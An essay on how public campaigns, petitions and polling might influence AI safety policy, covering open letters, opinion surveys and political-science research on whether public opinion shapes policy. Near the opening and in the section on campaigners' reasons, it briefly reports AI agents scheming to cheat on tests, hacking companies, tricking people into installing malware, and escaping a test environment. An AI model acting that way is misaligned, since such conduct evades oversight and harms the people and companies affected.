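# Public vigilance and civic engagement on AI safety: what they can achieve

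## What the public is asked to do, and how it is supposed to help

Civic engagement on AI safety is what people who neither build AI systems nor hold public office do to make those systems less dangerous. They read about the risks, sign petitions, write to legislators, march, vote, and occasionally cancel subscriptions. AI safety means the work and rules that aim to prevent serious harm from AI. This harm can come from misuse, such as a criminal using a model to write malware, from accidents, or from loss of human control, where a system pursues something its operators never wanted and they struggle to stop it. Loss of control used to be mostly a subject for thought experiments, but the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three state laws, cites recent reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat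 on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

People who warn about the dangers of AI tend to end by asking the public to stay informed, keep watch and speak up. It is less obvious how this makes an AI system safer, and campaigners seldom explain it in full.

### Who decides, and who the public is

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, choose what to build, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. Legislators write the rules, and in the United States state legislators have so far written more of them than Congress has. Regulators enforce the laws through inspections and fines, and courts decide who pays when something goes wrong. According to the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind most of the appeals described below, in 2026 Illinois passed a safety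 bill, President Trump signed an executive order on AI, Florida opened a criminal probe of an AI company and the EU enforced its AI Act. Ordinary citizens made none of these decisions and at most had some effect on the people who did.

"The public" is a loose term that covers several overlapping groups. A stakeholder is anyone who is affected by a decision about AI or can affect it, even without a formal say, which now includes nearly everyone. Most citizens have some view of AI but give it little thought. A much smaller group, called an issue public, cares enough about one issue to follow it and act on it, for example by reading bills and attending hearings. Journalists uncover facts that companies would rather not disclose. Advocacy groups turn people's general worries into specific demands and pay someone to lobby legislators for them. Some communities have already been harmed. Megan Garcia,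 who endorsed one of the declarations below, sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide.

The size of each group can matter less than salience, which is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, whichever side they take. A senator who learns that 70% of voters want stricter AI rules, but that none of them would change their vote over it, has learned very little that bears on re-election. The senator has more reason to respond to 5% of voters who would change their vote.

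### Five appeals in three and a half years

The current run of appeals began on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter. The signers asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nine days later, FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to end AI research or pull existing products off the market. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected one, and that a "race to the bottom" kept executives from stopping. Musk went on to found his own AI laboratory, xAI, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

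The letter therefore failed to get what it asked for, but FLI argues that it achieved something else. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what followed: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, congressional hearings on large-scale risks, and emergency meetings at the White House. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, added that the letter had made headlines around the world, which is hard to dispute. But ChatGPT, released less than four months before the letter, would have got officials' attention by itself, and EU governments had begun writing general-purpose AI into their draft in 2022. A list of later events cannot establish the letter's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

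By contrast, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, asked for almost nothing in May 2023. Its one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That left little to object to, which probably helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit that November, though it is unclear how much the statement contributed. Its most lasting use may be as a citation, since campaigners in 2026 still link to it under the words "human extinction".

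By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had stopped asking companies for restraint and wanted a prohibition. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon among the signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* also lists five Nobel laureates, and describes the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

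FLI's stated aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A bishop or a retired general may already be worried but keep quiet for fear of being the only one. Knowing that others worry, and that they know this about each other, makes it easier to speak up, so the statement could work even if it changed nobody's mind about the risk.

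No government has enacted the ban, but eleven months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that goes further. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas FLI's signers set two conditions for lifting their ban. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

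The fourth appeal is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI released in March. It came out of a January meeting at a Marriott in New Orleans. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), FLI brought together about 90 political, religious and community leaders, who learned who else was attending only when they walked into the room. The declaration has 33 principles, though AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) puts the number at 34. One repeats the superintelligence prohibition nearly word for word. Others cover off-switches, labels on AI-generated content, a bar on legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

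There are enough principles to appeal to nearly everybody, and the endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the San Joaquin River Club, Inc., Susan Rice, Glenn Beck and Ralph Nader. But supporters who agree that Washington should act can still want conflicting policies. On 15 September 2026, FLI gathered several hundred supporters in Washington for what it called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders told them that Trump should negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren came out for a pause the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

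YouTubers including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt are behind the most recent campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*. It asks visitors to sign a two-sentence statement in favour of "a global slowdown through international agreements". The creators want governments to track AI chips much as they track nuclear material, and they want an international watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. CAIS promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026.

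FLI wrote to laboratories in 2023, but by 2026 campaigners were writing to governments about the laboratories. Musk signed the pause letter and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the extinction statement, yet both now appear as villains in the mass petition for the Pro-Human Declaration.

### How many is "millions"?

The day after the assembly, American local television carried a Scripps News report, *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). The known signature counts do not reach the millions claimed in its headline.

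The superintelligence statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and later 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaigning group. The institute's list of open letters shows 134,015, most likely a later total for the same statement. Ekō also runs the mass petition for the Pro-Human Declaration. In early September 2026, Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) asked visitors to "Help reach 1 Million signatures", and in November Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* was still asking for help to reach that target. If that petition were one signature short of its target and nobody had signed both documents, the two would total about 1.13 million. A separate petition to Congress, Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, adds 29,455.

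The claim of "millions" may instead rest on the memberships of endorsing organizations. The American Federation of Teachers has roughly 1.8 million members, but its endorsement doesn't mean they have all read the 33 principles. Team Human's figure of more than 300 million subscribers is an even looser measure of support. Rober alone accounts for 83.1 million of them, a viewer who follows six of the channels is counted six times, and people who subscribed for entertainment weren't endorsing a treaty. Polls make it quite believable that millions of people agree with the demands, but agreeing in a poll takes less effort than signing, and most of what campaigners eventually need takes more effort than either.

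### What campaigners ask for

The public is mostly asked to do small things, the smallest of which is to learn about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026) records that the institute set aside up to $8 million for advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley. People are also asked to keep following what companies and officials do after the headlines stop, and to raise the alarm when something looks wrong, which takes more patience.

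Speaking covers signatures, letters and phone calls, and it matters which politicians receive them. Team Human collects postal codes so that each American signature can go to the signer's own representative. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners did something similar when they lobbied a Democratic commission against preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws. Of the roughly 25,000 petitions described in the group's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*, more than 3,000 came from the districts of the commission's three co-chairs. Those 3,000 probably had more influence than the other 22,000, because the co-chairs need those people's votes.

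Voting and joining a group require a longer commitment. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, asks people to do both. It is recruiting volunteers and donors now to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election. None of the five appeals includes a request to cancel a subscription or switch to a safer company's product, although a boycott is the only one of these forms of pressure that ordinary customers can put on a frontier developer without going through a politician.

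### The chain from attention to safety

Ekō comes closest to stating the theory explicitly. Its *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that enough signatures will give "brave lawmakers a political mandate" to pass protective laws. Team Human similarly says that governments will not act until they see how much the public cares. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is roughly that an appeal makes people aware of a danger, they become concerned, and their concern becomes salient enough to compete with rent and the price of petrol. These people then take some action. Someone with power makes a different decision, and someone enforces it. The enforced decision then lowers the risk, but only if it was a good decision.

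That makes seven links. For illustration only, with invented numbers, suppose that each link passes on 60% of what reaches it, which is generous for some of them. The share that survives to the end is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.028,

or just under 3%. At 50% per link it is less than 1%. No single link has to break for the appeal to come to almost nothing.

A small group can skip the first four links if its members are already informed, worried and willing to act, and they bring a drafted amendment to the one legislator whose vote decides the matter. With only three links left, their overall chance of success is 0.6³ ≈ 0.22, nearly eight times as high. Even if having no crowd behind them halved their chance of swaying the decision, their overall chance would still be about 11%.

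The same arithmetic can help a campaign decide where to put its effort. Raising any one link from 60% to 90% multiplies the final result by one and a half. A link already at 90% has almost no room to improve, while one at 10% can double twice. If most of a campaign's audience has already heard the warning, another video will add little, but checking whether a regulator has hired any inspectors might help a lot.

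The model is crude. A law either passes or fails, so it can't be 3% enacted. A hearing or a lawsuit also makes news, which starts the chain again with new people. And the group with the amendment may get its meeting only because the legislator has noticed the petitions, in which case the mass campaign deserves part of the credit.

The multiplication also ignores differences in what people are concerned about. On Team Human's site, creators who signed the same demand for a global slowdown give different reasons. Joseph's Machines cites a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a company. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and also worries about critical thinking and creativity. A legislator could respond to Nikole's environmental concern by passing and fully enforcing a strict law on data centres'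 water use, without reducing the danger that Joseph's Machines cites.

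## What people think about AI, and how much it matters to them

Most Americans already agree with the campaigners that AI is developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of US adults held this view, 27% called the pace about right and 8% called it too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the "too quickly" share at 63% in February. Fox News found the same view among six in ten registered voters early in the year, and YouGov (2026) found it among 71% of Americans in May.

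People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to step in. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens answered "too little" and 8% "too much" between 17 February and 20 March 2026. The center repeated the question between 16 June and 19 July, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts "too little" at 68%, a rise within the margin of error. The panel's views did shift on another question, with opposition to new data centres nearby rising by 12 points over the same months.

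People agree less about who should do the regulating. In December 2025, Fox News found voters split among the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president. Annenberg's spring survey offered only two choices, and 52% picked the federal government, 15% picked the states, and a third weren't sure. Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws could cite the Annenberg result, while opponents could cite the Fox one.

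### How the question changes the answer

Pew and AP-NORC found majorities of nearly the same size who think AI is moving too fast, but Pew also let respondents say they weren't sure, and 16% did. In Pew's poll, 21% called the pace right or too slow, compared with 35% in AP-NORC's. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of those who call the pace right or too slow have no firm view.

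In July 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for making companies disclose safety-test results, and the same for independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Respondents had little obvious reason to say no to either, and a question that named something they would have to give up would be a tougher test of their support.

Support for caution on AI mostly holds when polls mention possible drawbacks, such as slower development. In the December Fox poll, eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted it developed rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in late September 2026, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 91% considered AI guardrails important and 86% backed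 independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented the case against regulation to 1,202 adults. Majorities of both parties were receptive to the argument that rules may harm innovation, but majorities of both still favoured all five regulatory proposals in the survey.

But slower AI development would hurt companies, or the country's position in a race, and respondents may not expect to lose anything themselves. Support can fall when people would have to pay. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. None of the safety questions above included a personal cost like that, and support for mandatory testing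 might also fall if it made a chatbot subscription $5 more expensive.

Naming China in a poll question may also change which people sound cautious. In the December Fox poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose careful development. When Fox asked a few weeks later only whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, the over-65s were more worried. Older voters may dislike the pace of AI but dislike the thought of losing to China even more. However, subgroups in a single poll are small, so the reversal could be partly noise.

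Polls from campaign groups need closer reading, because the sponsor wants a particular answer. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" and gave examples in the same sentence, including nuclear weapons and blackmail. Surprisingly, only 63% said yes.

The AI Policy Institute, which argues for stronger safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. The standards option mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the alternative left all responsibility with users, which is close to a straw man. But when Annenberg asked a much more neutral question, the same share, 8%, said the government had done too much. The institute's wording may have raised the 78%, but it probably didn't create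 the large gap between the two options.

In the same poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, and they preferred standards by 66% to 21%. The result is awkward for the campaigns to ban superintelligence, but it doesn't show that voters reject the ban in FLI's superintelligence statement, which is less strict than the one in the poll. It does suggest that many people who say "too fast" would let developers carry on but want them to be careful.

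### Which dangers people have in mind

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. Others who want AI to slow down may be thinking of a child's chatbot or of bioweapons.

Annenberg asked whether AI's effect on each of 13 areas over the next ten years would be positive, negative or equally both. The table shows ten of those areas.

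| Area | Expect harm | Expect benefit | Asked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | Summer |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | Summer |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% | Summer |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% | Summer |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% | Summer |
| Mental health | 48% | 17% | Spring |
| Creative arts | 43% | 22% | Spring |
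| The economy | 38% | 19% | Spring |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 14% | Spring |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% | Spring |

The 13 areas include neither loss of human control nor scams, so the surveys can't show how those dangers rank. AP-NORC did ask about control, and about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and slightly under half said it of competing with China. The figure for human control probably overstates how much people worry about losing it, since hardly anyone would tell a pollster that they oppose human control.

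The ranking also depends on how pollsters ask. Far more of Annenberg's respondents expected harm to jobs than to utility bills. But in the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. People can expect AI to damage the job market and still worry more about their electricity bills.

More Americans expect AI to cut jobs in the country than worry about losing their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. Most workers seem to expect the losses to fall on other people.

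### Party, age and registration

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree that AI is advancing too quickly, but they differ more on regulation. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. A few weeks later, Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it. Some Republicans evidently dislike the pace but don't want more regulation, which fits their party's general view of government.

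The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes AI regulation as the least polarised of eight issues in its spring survey, but the margin was only one point. The survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each issue better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. The gap on prescription drug prices was 66 points, according to the full results published in May. AI regulation also drew the most "about the same" answers, at 24%, so opinion may not be settled yet. AP-NORC found that few people think either party is better at handling AI, so a voter who wants stricter rules has no obvious party to reward.

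Figures for independents are not very reliable. Annenberg first reported that 72% of independents in its spring survey said "too little," but its August report gave 61% for the same survey. The center had changed how it sorted people into parties, which increased the number of independents from 115 to 162.

Pollsters seldom separate voters from non-voters on AI, but the Demand Progress poll allows a rough estimate for people who aren't registered to vote. Among its 2,000 adults, 76% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, and among the 1,700 registered voters it was 79%. If the registered voters are a subset of the adults, as the counts imply, the share among the remaining 300 is

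(0.76 × 2,000 − 0.79 × 1,700) / 300 ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%, give or take six points for rounding alone. On this evidence, people who can't vote are less keen on safety rules than people who can. Age points the other way. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, against 30% of those over 65, and young Americans are much less likely to turn out. So it isn't clear whether concern about AI is stronger among voters.

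### Many agree, few vote on it

Every worry described so far, except the truck driver's, came in reply to a question about AI. Gallup regularly asks a more open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents can name more than one. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 26% of 1,001 adults named the government or poor leadership, 14% the cost of living, and 3% unemployment or jobs. Some of that 3% may have had AI in mind, but fewer than 0.5% of respondents named the advancement of computers or technology. That share was also below 0.5% in July and had not risen above 1% in any month since December 2025 (Gallup, 2026).

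More people call AI important when pollsters include it in a list of issues. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes, behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%). But those five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues, and being named is weak evidence that an issue is a high priority. Gallup's October survey asked registered voters how important each of several issues was to their vote for Congress. The economy, healthcare and Iran ranked highest, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Iran was "extremely important" to 47% and data-centre construction to 30%, though a voter can oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use without caring about AI safety.

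Just before the US midterm elections, a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked registered voters for their single top issue. The cost of living came first with 48%, followed by democratic norms with 26% and immigration with 13%, which leaves about 13% for everything else, including AI (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). In the same poll, 42% called limiting data-centre construction very important or the most important issue.

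A legislator has good reason to care about these differences. In Annenberg's summer figures, 68% think the government has done too little and 8% think it has done too much. Suppose a share *a* of the large group and a share *b* of the small one would change their vote over a safety bill. A legislator who backs the bill gains 0.68*a* and loses 0.08*b*, and so loses more votes than they gain if *b* is more than 0.68 / 0.08 = 8.5 times *a*.

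Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 1%, *b* is 10% and 300,000 people vote in the district. The legislator then gains 2,040 votes from the bill and loses 2,400, even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than eight to one. A tenfold difference is plausible, since people whose salaries or investments depend on AI have a much stronger reason to vote on it than people who are vaguely uneasy.

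If campaigners persuaded another tenth of the district to want more regulation, and 1% of those people based their vote on it, that would add 300 votes. Raising *a* from 1% to 2% among people who already agree would add 2,040 votes.

In the spring, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' top concerns in November. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation and the cost of living came up in 93% of answers, and AI or data centres in 6%.

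Salience can change much faster than opinion, however. In February 2026, fewer than 0.5% of Gallup's respondents named war in the Middle East as a top problem. After the war with Iran began, the share rose to 5% in March and 8% in April, then fell to 4% by June. A serious AI accident could raise the salience of AI just as quickly, but it might fade before Congress could pass a law.

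## When public opinion changes policy

With the invented numbers above, a legislator can ignore a large but half-interested majority and lose nothing. Political scientists have studied what real governments do for decades, mostly by measuring either responsiveness or congruence. Responsiveness is how much policy changes when public opinion changes, and congruence is whether a policy matches what the majority wants at a given moment. Responsiveness does not guarantee congruence. If support for a policy rises from 60% to 80% in every American state and ten states then adopt it, those ten have responded, but the other forty still lack a policy that large majorities want.

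In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien give two reasons to expect politicians to pay at least some attention to public opinion. Politics became a career during the twentieth century, so politicians care more reliably about re-election, and polls have made it easier to find out what voters want.

### How often governments follow the majority

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. It identified 357 cases in which answers to a repeated survey question had shifted significantly, and examined how policy had changed about a year later. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 cases, in the opposite direction in 78, and not at all in 120, with 6 unclear. When policy did move, it matched the direction of opinion about 66% of the time (153 of 231 cases), compared with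 the 50% expected by chance. The match was closest for large, lasting shifts on salient issues.

When policy changes in the same direction as public opinion, that doesn't prove that opinion caused the change. A reactor accident could turn both voters and officials against nuclear power without either group influencing the other. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion, but they also warned against assuming that American government is responsive in all cases.

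Twenty years later, in 2003, the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research. Opinion had some effect on policy in about three-quarters of the estimates he pooled. The effect was larger on issues the public cared more about, and it stayed substantial when researchers allowed for interest groups and elites. Burstein stressed in later work that researchers can only study questions pollsters have asked, and pollsters ask about things people already care about. They rarely ask, for example, how many days an AI developer should have to report an accident. The average effect of opinion across all government decisions is therefore probably much smaller than the published average.

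For a 2012 article, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each US state and found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. They also found that states with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it. Both can be true if states tend to act only once support is far above 50%. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up, confirmed the shortfall with newer data but found some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to change a policy to match majority opinion when the majority was large, which is mildly encouraging for AI safety rules that poll at 80% or 90%.

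Surveys are a shaky guide to what people would choose if it counted, so Matsusaka (2025) used referendums instead. In some states, citizens who dislike a new law can collect signatures and force a popular vote on it, which shows what each district wanted. The data set in a draft, Matsusaka (2024), covers 4,094 votes by legislators on 32 such laws in nine states. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin would manage 50%. If legislators followed their district on a share *m* of votes and tossed a coin on the rest, then

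*m* + (1 − *m*) / 2 = 0.66, so *m* = 0.32.

They would be following public opinion in the district on about a third of votes. But opponents only seek a referendum when they think a law is unpopular, so ordinary votes may match opinion more often.

### Gilens and Page on whose opinion counts

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who had also studied the question three decades earlier, published the best-known study in this field in 2014. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th percentile of income, whom they called average citizens, and at the 90th, whom they called economic elites. They also scored the balance of powerful interest groups for and against each change, and recorded whether the government adopted it within four years.

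Next they ran regressions to see how well each of the three predicted the outcome, first alone and then together. The coefficients below come from their article, as Bashir (2015) reprints them. A larger coefficient means policy moved more with that group's preferences.

| Predictor | Alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

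A regression with several predictors measures what each one adds when the others are held fixed. Average citizens' preferences predicted policy well on their own, but they added almost nothing once Gilens and Page accounted for what the affluent and interest groups wanted. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and journalists went further, calling the United States an oligarchy.

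That result would seriously undermine the theory behind mass campaigns on AI if it were right, but it depends on separating the influence of two groups who mostly want the same things. Across the 1,779 questions, support among middle-income and affluent people correlates at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for shared survey error. Nearly all the information about who has influence therefore comes from the relatively few questions on which the two groups disagree.

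Bashir tested the method on artificial data with the same correlations, in which he had set the true influence of average citizens himself. When he set their coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the elites, the method still estimated it as essentially zero in over 20% of trials. He also calculated that a true value of 0.41 was about 40% as likely as 0.03 to produce the published result. That is a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 to 1, so anyone who already thought it quite likely that average citizens have real influence should still think so. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

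*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, takes a simpler approach to the same data, counting how often each side got its way when the middle and the rich disagreed. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies. In the remaining 185 cases, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that could easily be chance. The rich did better at getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich favoured, against 26% of those that only the middle favoured. These figures don't look like domination by the rich, but they also don't show whether either group caused the outcomes.

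Much of the later argument is about what to call it when average citizens get what they want because richer people want it too. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, calls this coincidental representation and points out that it can happen even when the two groups' levels of support differ. Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of rich people want more school funding, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The gap is 12 points on both policies, but a politician who listened to either group would put schools first.

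Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that, on this account, ordinary citizens benefit from a policy but do not cause it. That worry seems fair, since people who get the policies they want by coincidence have no way to insist on them once the coincidence ends. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that the stakes were small. Gilens had shown that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured, but giving the middle the same success rate on those policies would have changed only about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of the total.

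### A paradox in the data

In 2026 Enns went after the method itself. In earlier work, Gilens had tried to get round the overlap by analysing only policies on which one income group's support exceeded another's by more than ten points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, argues that this introduced Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears or reverses when someone pools them. Some invented numbers show how it works:

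| Who is keener | Low-income support | Affluent support | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The low-income group | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The low-income group | 70% | 50% | 35% |

In the first two rows, adoption is 5 points higher when low-income support is 20 points higher, and the same is true in the last two. But in the pooled table, average adoption is 35% whether low-income support is 30%, 50% or 70%, so the low-income group seems to have no influence. Average adoption still rises with affluent support, from 30% to 35% to 40%.

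A government that listened only to the affluent would also produce exactly these four rows, so although the paradox removes the evidence that poorer citizens have no influence, it isn't evidence that they have some. Enns largely accepts this and says that Gilens's data can't show which income group policy responds to. When he treats the public as a single group, he finds that policy change follows its preferences, even after allowing for the positions of business and mass-membership groups.

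The statistician Andrew Gelman wasn't convinced that the political conclusion changes much. In an exchange with Enns, he noted that proposals are still more likely to pass when the affluent like them more than other people do (Gelman 2026, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”*), which sounds close to what readers originally took from Gilens. Enns replied that legislators can't be reacting to gaps between income groups that they have no data on, so something else must explain the pattern, but he doesn't say what.

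They do agree that none of this data covers the truly rich. A household at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, an income Enns compares to that of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The people who finance frontier AI developers are far richer than the households it describes.

So the claim that ordinary citizens have no influence doesn't hold up, and neither does any precise estimate of their influence. The coefficient for interest groups has held up better, and it matters more for AI because the likely opponents of a safety rule are companies. Business groups' apparent influence comes partly from how many of them there are. As Bashir notes, Gilens and Page found that a business group and a mass-based group had roughly equal influence once they adjusted for the number of each.

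The same data give a rough base rate for popular proposals. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, the government made it within four years 47% of the time, compared with 23% when neither the middle nor the rich favoured it. Overwhelming support for mandatory safety tests might therefore double their chances of adoption, but only to slightly below even. AI is too new for this kind of test, because under Gilens and Page's four-year rule nobody can score a poll question from the summer of 2026 until 2030.

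### Why the timing is so uneven

Four years is a long time in AI, and a law that arrives after the accident it should have prevented is not much of a success. The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of why public attention is badly timed. His issue-attention cycle, from a 1972 essay on environmental politics, has five stages:

1. A problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
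2. A dramatic event brings alarm, along with great confidence that society can fix the problem.
3. People realise what a fix would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. They get discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue enters its own second stage.
5. The issue drops into a long twilight with occasional revivals, though agencies and programmes created at the peak often survive.

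Downs thought an issue was prone to this cycle if most people weren't suffering from it, if the suffering came from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if the issue wasn't exciting enough to hold attention. AI safety fits the first two conditions, since few people have had direct contact with a dangerous AI system and hundreds of millions find chatbots useful. It fits the third less well, because journalists keep having new models and incidents to write about. It isn't obvious which stage AI has reached. Hardly any Americans name technology as the country's top problem, which looks like stage one, but residents fighting a data centre are well into stage two.

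For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy over several years. He described three streams that run mostly independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the national mood and who holds office. When the three come together, they open a policy window, a brief opportunity to change policy.

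Drug regulation shows how much the response to a scandal depends on which proposal is ready. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill aimed largely at drug prices when, in 1962, news spread that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. The disaster made drug legislation urgent, and Congress passed a version of his bill within months. Much of the law's content came from his earlier work. Its best-known provision made companies prove that new drugs work, even though the scandal was about harm and American regulators had never approved thalidomide for sale.

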